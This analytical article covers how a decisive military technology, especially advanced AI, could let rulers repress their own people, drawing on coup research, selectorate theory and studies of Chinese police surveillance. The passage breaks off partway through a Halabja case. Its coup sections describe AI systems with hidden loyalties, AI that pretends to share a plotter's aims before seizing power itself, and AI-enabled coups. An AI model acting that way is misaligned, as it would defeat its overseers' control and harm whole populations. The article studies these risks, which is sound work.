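# Domestic misuse of decisive military technology as a global risk

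## What makes a military technology decisive, and what counts as domestic misuse

People who study global risk now discuss the domestic misuse of decisive military technology mainly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, one state gains a technology that no rival can counter, and the people who command it use it to kill, repress or disempower the population they govern. Governments have turned ordinary weapons on their own people many times, but no outside power could stop a government that had a decisive weapon, and the harm might spread to the rest of the world or become permanent. The central question is how much the type of government in such a state matters to everyone else.

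Advanced AI is the main present candidate for a decisive military technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans; *superintelligence* would be far more capable still. The foreign and domestic sides of the problem are connected. The belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage might motivate a race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same belief implies both a risk of great-power war and a threat to liberal democracy. Evidence about how rulers behave with powerful weapons has to come from the older cases of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and air power.

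### Degrees of advantage

The strongest notion is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Advocates of an American race to be the first to build AI seldom use the term, but Mateusz argues in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis that they mean the same thing when they write of "robust military superiority" or a decisive economic and military lead.

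*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, which also requires that the owner be able to keep its position indefinitely. A government that dominated the world for three years and then lost its lead would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. Under either definition, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. For example, a state that could destroy all its rivals but would itself be destroyed in the exchange would not dominate them.

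It helps to keep three degrees apart:

- *Superiority in battle*: a force wins most engagements, though its opponents can still hold out, hide or retaliate.
- *Temporary monopoly*: one state alone has a weapon until others copy it, as the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949.
- *The ability to impose one's will on every rival*: Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

A *decisive military technology* gives the state that has it, its *holder*, military superiority that rivals can neither counter nor deter while the lead lasts. This standard is lower than Bostrom's because the lead may be short and the holder may lack the other means needed for world domination. Superiority in battle alone is not enough to meet it, and a monopoly on the technology is enough only if rivals have no other way to deter an attack, such as a huge conventional army or a nuclear arsenal.

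Sceptics point out that superiority in battle can achieve little. Mateusz writes that the United States was more powerful by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and that all three interventions failed. Iraq fits the claim less well than the other two, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein for good. In Afghanistan, American forces and their allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within weeks, then spent twenty years failing to secure the government they had put there. Defeating an army is different from controlling a population, which matters more for domestic misuse.

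Mateusz gives a more extreme example, North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. Even with such a large technological advantage, outsiders have not been able to impose anything on the islanders at what Mateusz calls an "acceptable moral cost". The main obstacle is moral, since India, which claims the island, could subdue it quickly if its government were willing to kill the people who live there. So the stronger side's restraint is part of what protects a weaker people, and governments differ a great deal in how restrained they are.

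### Doubts that anyone can attain it

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states that want to impose their preferences on less advanced ones. His co-author Nikita Lalwani attributed this check to *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and respond with a devastating one. A first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this capability.

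An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the whole enemy arsenal at once, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could also try to disable the systems that carry launch orders, or build a missile defence that lets almost nothing through. According to Patell and Guest, any such attempt must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below what the attacker would find unacceptably disastrous. That standard is very hard to meet. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to ruin several cities.

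An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds it far from obvious that AI could push those odds close to certainty. American nuclear weapons are spread across missiles, bombers and submarines, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network. Physics also limits how far a usable trace of a submarine's engine noise travels through churning seawater. The analysis does allow that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a rival's countermeasures.

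*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. An OpenAI document on international security describes one way this could happen. In its thought experiment, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the newest American missile submarines would face detection methods that their designers had not expected until long after the submarines retired. The scenario leaves out that the submarines' owner could also use AI to make them harder to find, so the danger depends on one side having faster research than the other.

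Much therefore depends on the size of the lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that there is no fixed threshold that a country wins by reaching a week early. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), some experts expect a small gap to become a large one because, once AI systems do most AI research, each generation will speed up the next and whoever starts the process first will pull away.

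The faster capabilities improve, the larger the advantage from a given lead. In a simple model where both sides' capabilities double every $D$ months, a leader who is $L$ months ahead is $2^{L/D}$ times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capabilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month.

A factor of 64 on some scale of AI capability does not by itself give a country a fleet or a missile shield, because new designs have to go through testing, procurement and manufacturing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies that suggests AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. It adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor with today's systems but fail against one that is only slightly behind. The writer Dan Wang, quoted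 in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks Chinese laboratories would follow American ones closely, so a lead could be decisive only if it took effect immediately.

No public evidence shows that any state held a decisive AI advantage in late 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues still called superintelligence only a theoretical possibility, and in December, RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicted that discoveries made with AI would spread rapidly to America's rivals. Many people still take the possibility of such an advantage seriously because AI already speeds up research, perhaps including research on AI itself. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

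### Domestic misuse

The doubts about nuclear deterrence concern foreign rivals. Citizens have no nuclear deterrent against their own government, so a military technology that falls far short of enabling world domination could still give that government overwhelming power at home.

*Domestic misuse* is the use or threatened use of a technology by those in command to kill, repress or disempower people under their rule, whether or not local law permits it. Threats count because armed drones over every public square may repress people without ever firing. *Disempower* covers harm without bloodshed, as when a government uses automated systems to identify opposition organisers and removes their supporters from the electoral roll. *People under their rule* includes colonial subjects, stateless residents and the inhabitants of occupied land as well as citizens.

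Lawful policing also uses force, sometimes deadly, on people under a government's rule. It is repression when commanders use facial recognition to pick people out for their politics, religion or ethnicity, but not when police use it to find a murder suspect, arrest him on a warrant and bring him before a judge who is free to release him. The distinction depends on why the police chose these people and whether anyone outside the chain of command could have overruled the choice. Reasonable people will still disagree about some cases, such as a programme that collects everybody's messages with the approval of a genuine but secret court.

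Illegality is a simple test of misuse but an unreliable one, because the people in command may also write the law. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped German Jews of citizenship. South Africa's pass laws made it a crime for Black South Africans to be in many places without the right papers, and a policeman who arrested them for it acted legally. Under this test, a regime could erase its whole record of misuse by decree. The test would also count illegal acts that repress nobody, such as an official breaking a data-protection rule while searching for a lost child.

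Domestic misuse differs from foreign aggression in that its victims live under the rule of those who harm them. An army that bombs a foreign city commits aggression or wages war, but once it administers the city, its abuse of the residents also counts as domestic misuse.

Accidents differ from misuse because nobody in command intended the harm. Fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan sickened people who lived nearby, and the governments responsible were grossly careless, but they were not using the bomb to subdue those people. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and attacks the population would also count as an accident under this definition, however severe the harm. In practice, the two may be hard to tell apart, since a government that ordered an attack has a strong incentive to blame the AI.

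### The state, the regime and the people in command

Particular people, not "the United States" or "China", would decide to turn a weapon on anyone. A *state* is the lasting organisation that governs a territory. A *regime* is the rules and people through which someone rules that state for a time. Within the regime, a much smaller group *commands the technology*, meaning that its orders take effect. These three can change separately. A state can keep its name and borders while its regime changes completely, and a general or an official can seize control of a weapon that the constitution assigns to somebody else.

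In discussing promises between countries, Patell and Guest note that models of international bargaining commonly give each state fixed aims, even though the officials who make decisions change, and so do the aims of those who stay. They also note that private companies in the United States are currently best able to build powerful AI, although the government may buy or absorb what they make. Mateusz fears that a successful national project would concentrate power in a small ruling class of the government and the AI's creators. In November 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contained this understanding. Even a firm rule of this kind would not settle which humans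 must take part, or how many.

The type of regime matters because it determines who can remove or restrain the people in command. A *democratic holder* is a state where free elections can remove the rulers and independent institutions, such as courts and a legislature, can check them between elections. An *authoritarian holder* lacks these means or has them only in name. Many governments hold elections that the opposition has no real chance of winning, which does not make them democratic. States also move between the categories. *Democratic backsliding* is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by officeholders, and it may be well advanced before observers agree to reclassify the state.

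Authoritarian regimes differ in how much they constrain their leaders. In a *personalist dictatorship*, no party, army or other elite effectively constrains the leader. The Soviet Union held no free elections under Stalin or Khrushchev, but nobody around Stalin could restrain him in his later years, whereas Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out of power in 1964. In 1964, more people could therefore have blocked a plan to use a new weapon on the population than in 1950.

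Domestic misuse becomes a *global risk* when it harms people far outside the holder's borders or when the harm becomes permanent on a scale that affects humanity's future. Repression that stays in one country and ends with its ruler is not a global risk in this sense, even if it is among the worst crimes in history. Permanence of this kind is called *lock-in*, meaning that nobody inside or outside a regime can change it or its values any longer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list a stable, global authoritarian regime among the catastrophic outcomes of advanced AI, along with loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless actors, and war. In their judgment, which is not based on measurement, the risk of a bad lock-in is high if the United States races to build the technology in a national project. They include authoritarian power grabs among the ways such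 a project could fail.

### Four technologies against the definitions

A military technology poses the full risk only if it can defeat rivals and a government can also use it against some of its own people while sparing the rest. The second condition matters because rulers need a country left to govern.

| Technology | Does it defeat rivals? | Can a government use it selectively on a population? |
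|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Only if rivals cannot retaliate | Hardly: blast and fallout kill supporters and opponents alike |
| Nerve gas | No: masks, protective suits and retaliation blunt it | By place, but not by person |
| Facial recognition | No: it finds people, and rivals can have it too | Yes, person by person, if police act on the matches |
| Future AI-directed drone force | Possibly, with a large lead and an answer to nuclear retaliation | In principle yes, down to one person |

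Nuclear weapons changed relations between states more than any other weapon, but they are of little use to a government for controlling its own population. Even threatening a rebellious province with them lacks credibility, because the government would be poisoning its own land. Nerve gas cannot win a war against a prepared army, but it can empty a village or city district whose inhabitants have no masks, as the governments of Iraq and Syria showed. Those attacks were domestic misuse, even though nerve gas was never a decisive technology. Facial recognition is more selective than either weapon and harms nobody until someone acts on its results.

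Only the drone force could plausibly be both militarily decisive and usable against a state's own population, and it does not exist yet. Amadori and colleagues list tightly coordinated, massive drone swarms among the weapons that believers in AI dominance expect. It is doubtful that such a swarm could defeat a nuclear power, for the same reasons that apply to other AI weapons. Domestic use would require much less, because the targets have no air defences and the machines would only need to recognise a person, reach him and harm him.

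A regime can also use separate systems for defense against other states and control at home. Nuclear weapons can keep foreign armies out while police and informers watch the population, roughly as in North Korea. This combination protects a government but doesn't let it dominate other countries. With AI, the same models, chips and factories could serve both purposes, so a state that built them to outmatch its rivals would already have much of what it needed to control its own people.

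## Why rulers need other people's cooperation, and how automation reduces that need

No ruler represses a country alone. An order to fire on a crowd or arrest ten thousand people passes from the ruler to ministers and generals, then to unit commanders, then to the soldiers and police who carry it out. Clerks list the people to be arrested, mechanics keep the trucks running and jailers find room for the prisoners. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, warn the targets or change sides. A drone force that could find and kill one person in a crowd would be dangerous at home partly because few people would have to agree to use it.

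Refusing an order to attack can protect people, but only if the ruler cannot quickly find somebody else to carry it out. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow who had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's special forces declined to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, the general commanding the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and the army went in and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

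### Whose support a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors distinguish the *selectorate*, everyone with some say in who rules, from the *winning coalition*, the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy the winning coalition is very roughly half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers, party bosses and businessmen. A ruler with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with money, land and posts. A ruler with a large one has too many supporters to pay individually, so it is cheaper to provide things everybody enjoys, such as roads and schools.

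In a simplified version of the model, small coalitions also cost less to keep loyal. Let $R$ be the ruler's revenue, $S$ the number of people in the selectorate and $W$ the number in the coalition. A challenger can promise each of his future supporters at most $R/W$. But if he later fills his coalition at random from the selectorate, a member of the present coalition who defects has only a $W/S$ chance of a place in it. The promise is therefore worth $(W/S)(R/W) = R/S$, and the ruler can keep each coalition member loyal by paying slightly more than that, at a total cost of about $WR/S$. With revenue of 1 billion dollars and a selectorate of 100,000, a coalition of 1,000 costs about 10 million dollars and a coalition of 100 about 1 million. If automation reduces the number of people a ruler depends on, he can keep more of the revenue for himself.

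Soldiers are the most dangerous members of a ruler's coalition. Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that a dictator who relies on an army to suppress the population gives that army the means to overthrow him. By his count, 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 of them in coups by insiders and 32 in popular uprisings. Dictators often protect themselves by splitting their forces into rival units or promoting relatives over competent officers, which makes the forces worse at fighting. Machines that could not join a coup would spare a dictator this trade-off, so he might want them more for protection from his generals than from protesters.

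Uprisings also depend on what soldiers do. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan explain this partly by defections. Soldiers are more likely to defect when their relatives and neighbours are in the crowd, as they often are in large peaceful protests, and campaigns do much better when security forces defect. The causation surely runs both ways, since soldiers also desert rulers who are already losing. Still, replacing soldiers with machines would remove this reason to defect, because machines have no relatives or neighbours in the crowd.

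Rulers have also needed cooperation over longer periods. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why elites gave other people the vote and finds that they often needed something in return. Mass armies required willing recruits, wars required taxes and industry required educated workers. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. Von Knebel argues that automation could weaken each of these needs, and with them ordinary citizens' bargaining power. The review focuses on transitions that rulers led or assisted, and leaves out revolutions, which favours explanations based on what elites wanted. It also has little on people who won rights when nobody needed them as soldiers. The argument is still plausible as one part of the explanation.

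George Orwell made a related argument in his October 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". He wrote that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be ages of despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He considered tanks, battleships and bombers despotic weapons and rifles democratic ones. The record since then is mixed. The United States and Britain acquired the most expensive weapons in history and stayed democratic. Von Knebel reports little correlation across countries between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and notes that Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

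For domestic misuse, the important quantity is how much force each cooperating person can supply, and a weapon's price may be the wrong measure. An aircraft carrier costs billions of dollars, but it also needs several thousand people to operate it. Small armed drones are cheap, so by Orwell's reasoning they should help rebels, and they sometimes do. But if one person can direct ten thousand of them, a ruler gains a great deal of force without relying on ten thousand people who might mutiny.

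### An illustration with a hundred commanders

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that an order succeeds only if 100 unit commanders all obey, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. If automation allows three commanders to do the same work, the chance rises to $0.95^3$, or about 86 per cent, even though each commander is no more loyal than before.

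A plan is also easier to keep secret when fewer people need to know about it. If each commander independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the plan, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent with a hundred commanders and 3 per cent with three.

The weakest assumption here is that soldiers decide independently whether to refuse, because refusals during a coup come in clusters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson explains coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They take the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to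 see whether anybody objects.

Suppose that refusals cluster because they depend on morale. Nine times out of ten morale is good, and each commander refuses with a probability of only 0.5 per cent. One time in ten morale is terrible, and each refuses with a probability of 45.5 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that all hundred obey is now about 55 per cent, almost a hundred times what it would be if they refused independently. This is because most refusals now happen when morale is terrible, and many commanders refuse the same order when one refusal would have been enough to block it.

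The other doubtful assumption is that the ruler needs every commander to obey. If 90 of the 100 are enough, the order succeeds about 99 per cent of the time when refusals are independent and about 90 per cent of the time when they cluster. Clustering therefore lowers the ruler's chances when he needs only most of his commanders, although it raises them when he needs unanimity.

| Who must obey | How refusals occur | Chance of success |
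|---|---|---|
| All of 100 commanders | Independently | 0.6% |
| All of 3 commanders | Independently | 86% |
| All of 100 commanders | In clusters | 55% |
| At least 90 of 100 commanders | Independently | 99% |
| At least 90 of 100 commanders | In clusters | 90% |
| 100 units run by copies of one AI model | All together or not at all | 95% |

The last row assumes that the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and that every copy makes the same decision. This greatly improves the odds for a ruler who needs every unit to obey, though a ruler who needs only 90 of the hundred would do slightly better with independent humans. The ruler could also test an order on the model in a simulation beforehand, which he could hardly do with a hundred colonels without telling them what he was planning.

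A seizure of power may require even less obedience than these figures suggest. Davidson told AXRP that the loyalty of 10 per cent of a force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a confused constitutional crisis. On this view, soldiers or machines would not stop a coup merely by declining to take part, and somebody would have to resist it.

### The case that AI removes the constraint

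Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest statement of the worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They use the term for an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of the human supporters earlier plotters needed. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies. They observe that mature democracies rarely experience military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Three developments could remove that protection.

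The most direct way for automation to reduce a ruler's need for cooperation is an AI workforce openly loyal to that ruler. Human staff have to be persuaded or paid, and they have scruples of their own, but a government could build AI systems to put one person's instructions first. Forethought gives the example of a state that buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out illegal orders, even if no one involved planned a coup at the start.

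A second possibility is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Such a system could enter the army or the civil service before anyone noticed. In April 2025 the authors judged that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without detection. They expected more advanced AI to make this easier, though they acknowledged that detection methods would improve too.

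The remaining risk factor, exclusive access to advanced AI, can arise even if AI does not already control any government weapons. If many groups had equally good AI for planning, persuasion, weapons research and hacking, they could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow instead, because fewer organisations will be able to afford the most advanced systems, and AI may replace the researchers inside them who now have to use those systems. Safety concerns could narrow access further, since companies have good reasons not to release a system that can design weapons. An executive or a president might demand an exception for himself, citing productivity or national security.

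After a coup, the same technology would weaken the usual forms of resistance. Davidson told AXRP that a military regime in Ghana handed power back because it had become very unpopular and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. A regime with enough capable AI could replace striking workers and uncooperative officials, and later the allies who had helped it take power.

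All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared, and the first two developments also depend on governments giving such AI a large role in their armies and ministries. The report offers scenarios and mechanisms but no measured probability. It is more convincing about why a leader would want obedient machines than about whether he could get them working before courts, rivals and his own officers found out. However, its argument does not require a whole army to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

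AI systems might refuse a leader's orders. Forethought thinks they will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, often when someone is attempting a coup. If a president and a supreme court each declare the other's orders illegal, a refusal to act could itself decide the outcome. Military commanders may also be unwilling to buy weapons that might refuse their orders. Unlike a human soldier, a machine can refuse only if somebody decides to build in that capacity.

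### Evidence from Chinese policing

No government has yet replaced its army with machines, so the best evidence comes from a smaller substitution of technology for people in the Chinese police. That evidence covers databases, cameras and facial recognition in the 2000s and 2010s, not the AI systems of the mid-2020s.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local authorities in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

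When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, so officials seem to have reacted to unrest rather than anticipated it. The researchers also made an estimate using only the variation in unrest linked to local weather, since thunderstorms can keep people off the streets without otherwise changing what the police want to buy. This gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

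The effect on later unrest was harder to measure because places prone to unrest buy more police AI, which can make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. Combining AI with new high-resolution cameras roughly halved the weather's effect on unrest, whereas cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no significant difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the results simply reflect well-run local government.

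The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the main version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level in versions that control for population. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not close to random, so some other feature of the prefectures that bought the most could explain part of the result. The researchers warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

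One study found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the kind of substitution the theory predicts, but on a small scale. The change affected new recruits, not the existing force, and the desk officers who read the system's output can still ignore a match or warn a friend.

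The purchases also helped build the industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, some of them for ordinary commercial customers. A government's demand for control can strengthen its wider AI sector. This supports the earlier point that a government can use the same firms for control at home and advantage abroad.

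An earlier paper, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), examines a different kind of cooperation, the acquiescence that governments buy from the public. In Xu's account, dictators do not know who their opponents are, because people who fear punishment hide their views. A government that cannot identify the radicals has to keep the moderates content, usually with public goods and welfare that reach everyone, because the radicals alone are too few to start a large protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the government can arrest them and spend less on pleasing everyone else, so Xu predicts more targeted repression and less general welfare.

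Xu tested it on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had completed each phase and counties that had not, a method known as *difference-in-differences*. The method assumes that without the systems, spending and arrests would have followed parallel trends in both groups, as they largely had before the systems arrived.

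Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more in the counties with the first-phase system, depending on the statistical model. The street cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, against an average of 0.13, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. The result held after he excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest. Welfare spending, agricultural spending and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, but he found no clear effect on school enrolment or the number of welfare centres. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so the extra security spending does not explain all of it.

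These measures have weaknesses. Police budgets pay for catching burglars as well as dissidents, and the list of prisoners, which human rights groups helped to compile, is certainly incomplete. By 2017 the counties with and without cameras had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most of the active dissidents or because people had learned to avoid the cameras.

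The two studies do not support the idea that technology had already made the people who carry out repression unnecessary. Spending on ordinary police and courts rose in Xu's counties, even though the central government paid for most of the surveillance system. The technology seems to have replaced some of the patrol officers the police would otherwise have hired, and part of the bargain with the general public. Xu suggests that surveillance also reduces a dictator's reliance on soldiers, and with it the risk of a military takeover, because the police can act before protests grow. That would ease Svolik's dilemma, but Xu did not test the claim.

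It is also unclear how well the findings apply outside China, which has unusually capable local governments and a large surveillance industry of its own. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative and case-based studies. The more recent work by Forethought and von Knebel extends the argument to much more capable AI but adds no new measurements of repression. It remains unknown whether police forces that adopted AI after 2020 became less dependent on human cooperation, though data on contracts and arrests could probably answer this question.

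Automation could also produce the opposition that surveillance is supposed to contain. If a government slows welfare growth while machines replace workers, more citizens will have grievances and fewer will have a wage to lose. People without jobs could not threaten to strike, but they could still protest in large numbers. Much depends on whether automation reaches offices and factories before it reaches the police. If it does, a ruler will face an angrier population with officers whose own relatives are out of work. If policing is automated first, the regime will no longer need anyone's cooperation to disperse protesters by the time people lose their economic leverage.

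### Could AI make autocrats less secure?

Some writers doubt that AI would serve autocrats. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a work of legal theory, argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that no state can hold to account. Laws and sanctions work on persons who can understand a rule and fear a penalty, but an AI system is not a legal person and does not fear prison. In his view, governments that build such systems into their basic functions give up control to something they cannot discipline, and authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies, just as even the most autocratic government cannot stop polluted air from crossing its border.

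This does not follow as easily as Veitch suggests. Governments control many things they cannot punish, including missiles and guard dogs, and a ruler who can switch a system off or retrain it does not need to hold it legally responsible. If control does fail, the argument applies equally to every state, so it gives autocrats no special reason to worry.

Svolik's dilemma gives a better reason. An autocrat who replaces soldiers with machines no longer has to trust the soldiers, but he has to trust whoever builds and maintains the machines. In the winning-coalition model, a ruler can keep supporters loyal with small rewards because he can replace them. A handful of engineers who alone understand the army's control system would be much harder to replace and could demand much more. They could also betray him. The hidden loyalties that Forethought describes would threaten a dictator as much as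 a parliament, and so would a rival with better hackers. Forethought adds that someone might carry out a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and hold power for a while before the systems take it themselves.

Dictatorships may be especially bad at noticing such problems. An engineer who reports that the leader's new guard force is unreliable risks being blamed for it, and there is no free press or opposition party to report it instead. Surveillance does not necessarily make up for these missing reports. Xu acknowledges that repression can make people hide their opinions more carefully, which leaves the government less well informed in the long run. He expects governments to respond by making repression less visible.

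A prudent autocrat might therefore keep humans in the chain of command, or buy from several suppliers and use their systems to monitor each other, as earlier dictators did with rival secret police forces. Either approach would restore some of the constraint that comes from needing other people's cooperation. But autocrats have accepted great risks to get rid of dangerous generals, and a ruler who expects a coup soon may well accept the risk that an automated system could fail him years later.

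Overthrowing the ruler would do little to help the population. If an engineer or a rival took over the machines, the new ruler would need no more cooperation from the public than the old one did.

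## How analysts establish that a government has used a technology against its own people

Governments do not publish accurate accounts of whom they repress, so the studies of Chinese policing had to use contracts, budgets and news reports. Gas attacks and mass detention are even harder to investigate because the accused government often controls the site, the witnesses and the files. An accusation that a government has used a technology against its own people can contain five separate claims, and proving one may not help establish the others.

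- *Capability*: the government has the technology. Inspectors can visit factories and stores, and analysts can study purchase records or the government's own declarations.
- *Deployment*: its forces used the technology at a particular place and time. Bomb fragments, chemical residues, flight records and police software can all help to show this.
- *Harm*: people suffered as a result. The evidence comes from medical examinations, graves, testimony and lists of names.
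- *Intent*: those who used the technology meant to harm or control these people. Orders and recordings show this best, though a long pattern of similar attacks also counts.
- *Responsibility*: particular officials ordered the act, or knew of it and did not stop or punish it.

Evidence that a government was able to use a weapon is easily mistaken for evidence that it used the weapon against its own people. Iraq declared to UN inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*. The declaration shows that Iraq could carry out chemical attacks, but Iraq was at war with Iran in all of those years, and the totals do not show who gassed a particular Kurdish town.

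### Halabja, 1988

By the night of 15 March 1988, Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas had nearly captured Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq close to the Iranian border. Iraqi forces shelled and bombed the town the next morning, and a gas attack followed in the afternoon. Most accounts put the dead at about 5,000. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* reports that a Kurdish researcher listed at least 3,200 victims by name. Local relief organisations gave a figure of 6,800 to the researcher Joost Hiltermann, who published it in *America Didn't Seem to Mind Poison Gas* (2003).

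A week after the attack on Halabja, a State Department spokesman said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons but that Iran might also have fired chemical shells. In later versions of the story, Iraq first bombed the town with mustard gas, and Iranian troops then mistook fleeing Kurds for Iraqi soldiers and fired hydrogen cyanide at them.

This theory depended on an inference about the poison. On the day the spokesman spoke, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a report that a cyanide compound had caused most of the casualties. The agency wrote that Iraq had never used this compound and that Iran had shown interest in it. A team from Médecins sans Frontières saw victims with blue cheeks and nails and concluded that cyanide was very probably one of the agents. But The Trench points out that cyanide should have turned the victims reddish, and that a heavy dose of sarin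 can produce the signs the team saw. Tabun, which Iraq had used since 1984, can also release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down. Iran's interest in cyanide was weak evidence that it even had a cyanide weapon, but the agency's report encouraged readers to treat that interest as evidence of use.

To kill thousands of people with cyanide shells, Iran would have needed stocks of them near the front, trained crews, and commanders with the authority to fire. There is hardly any public evidence that it had these. Survivors told American doctors that planes had dropped the chemicals while families were still at home. The Médecins sans Frontières team thought people had died without warning while driving, eating or fetching water, which does not fit the claim that Iranian gunners shelled a fleeing crowd.

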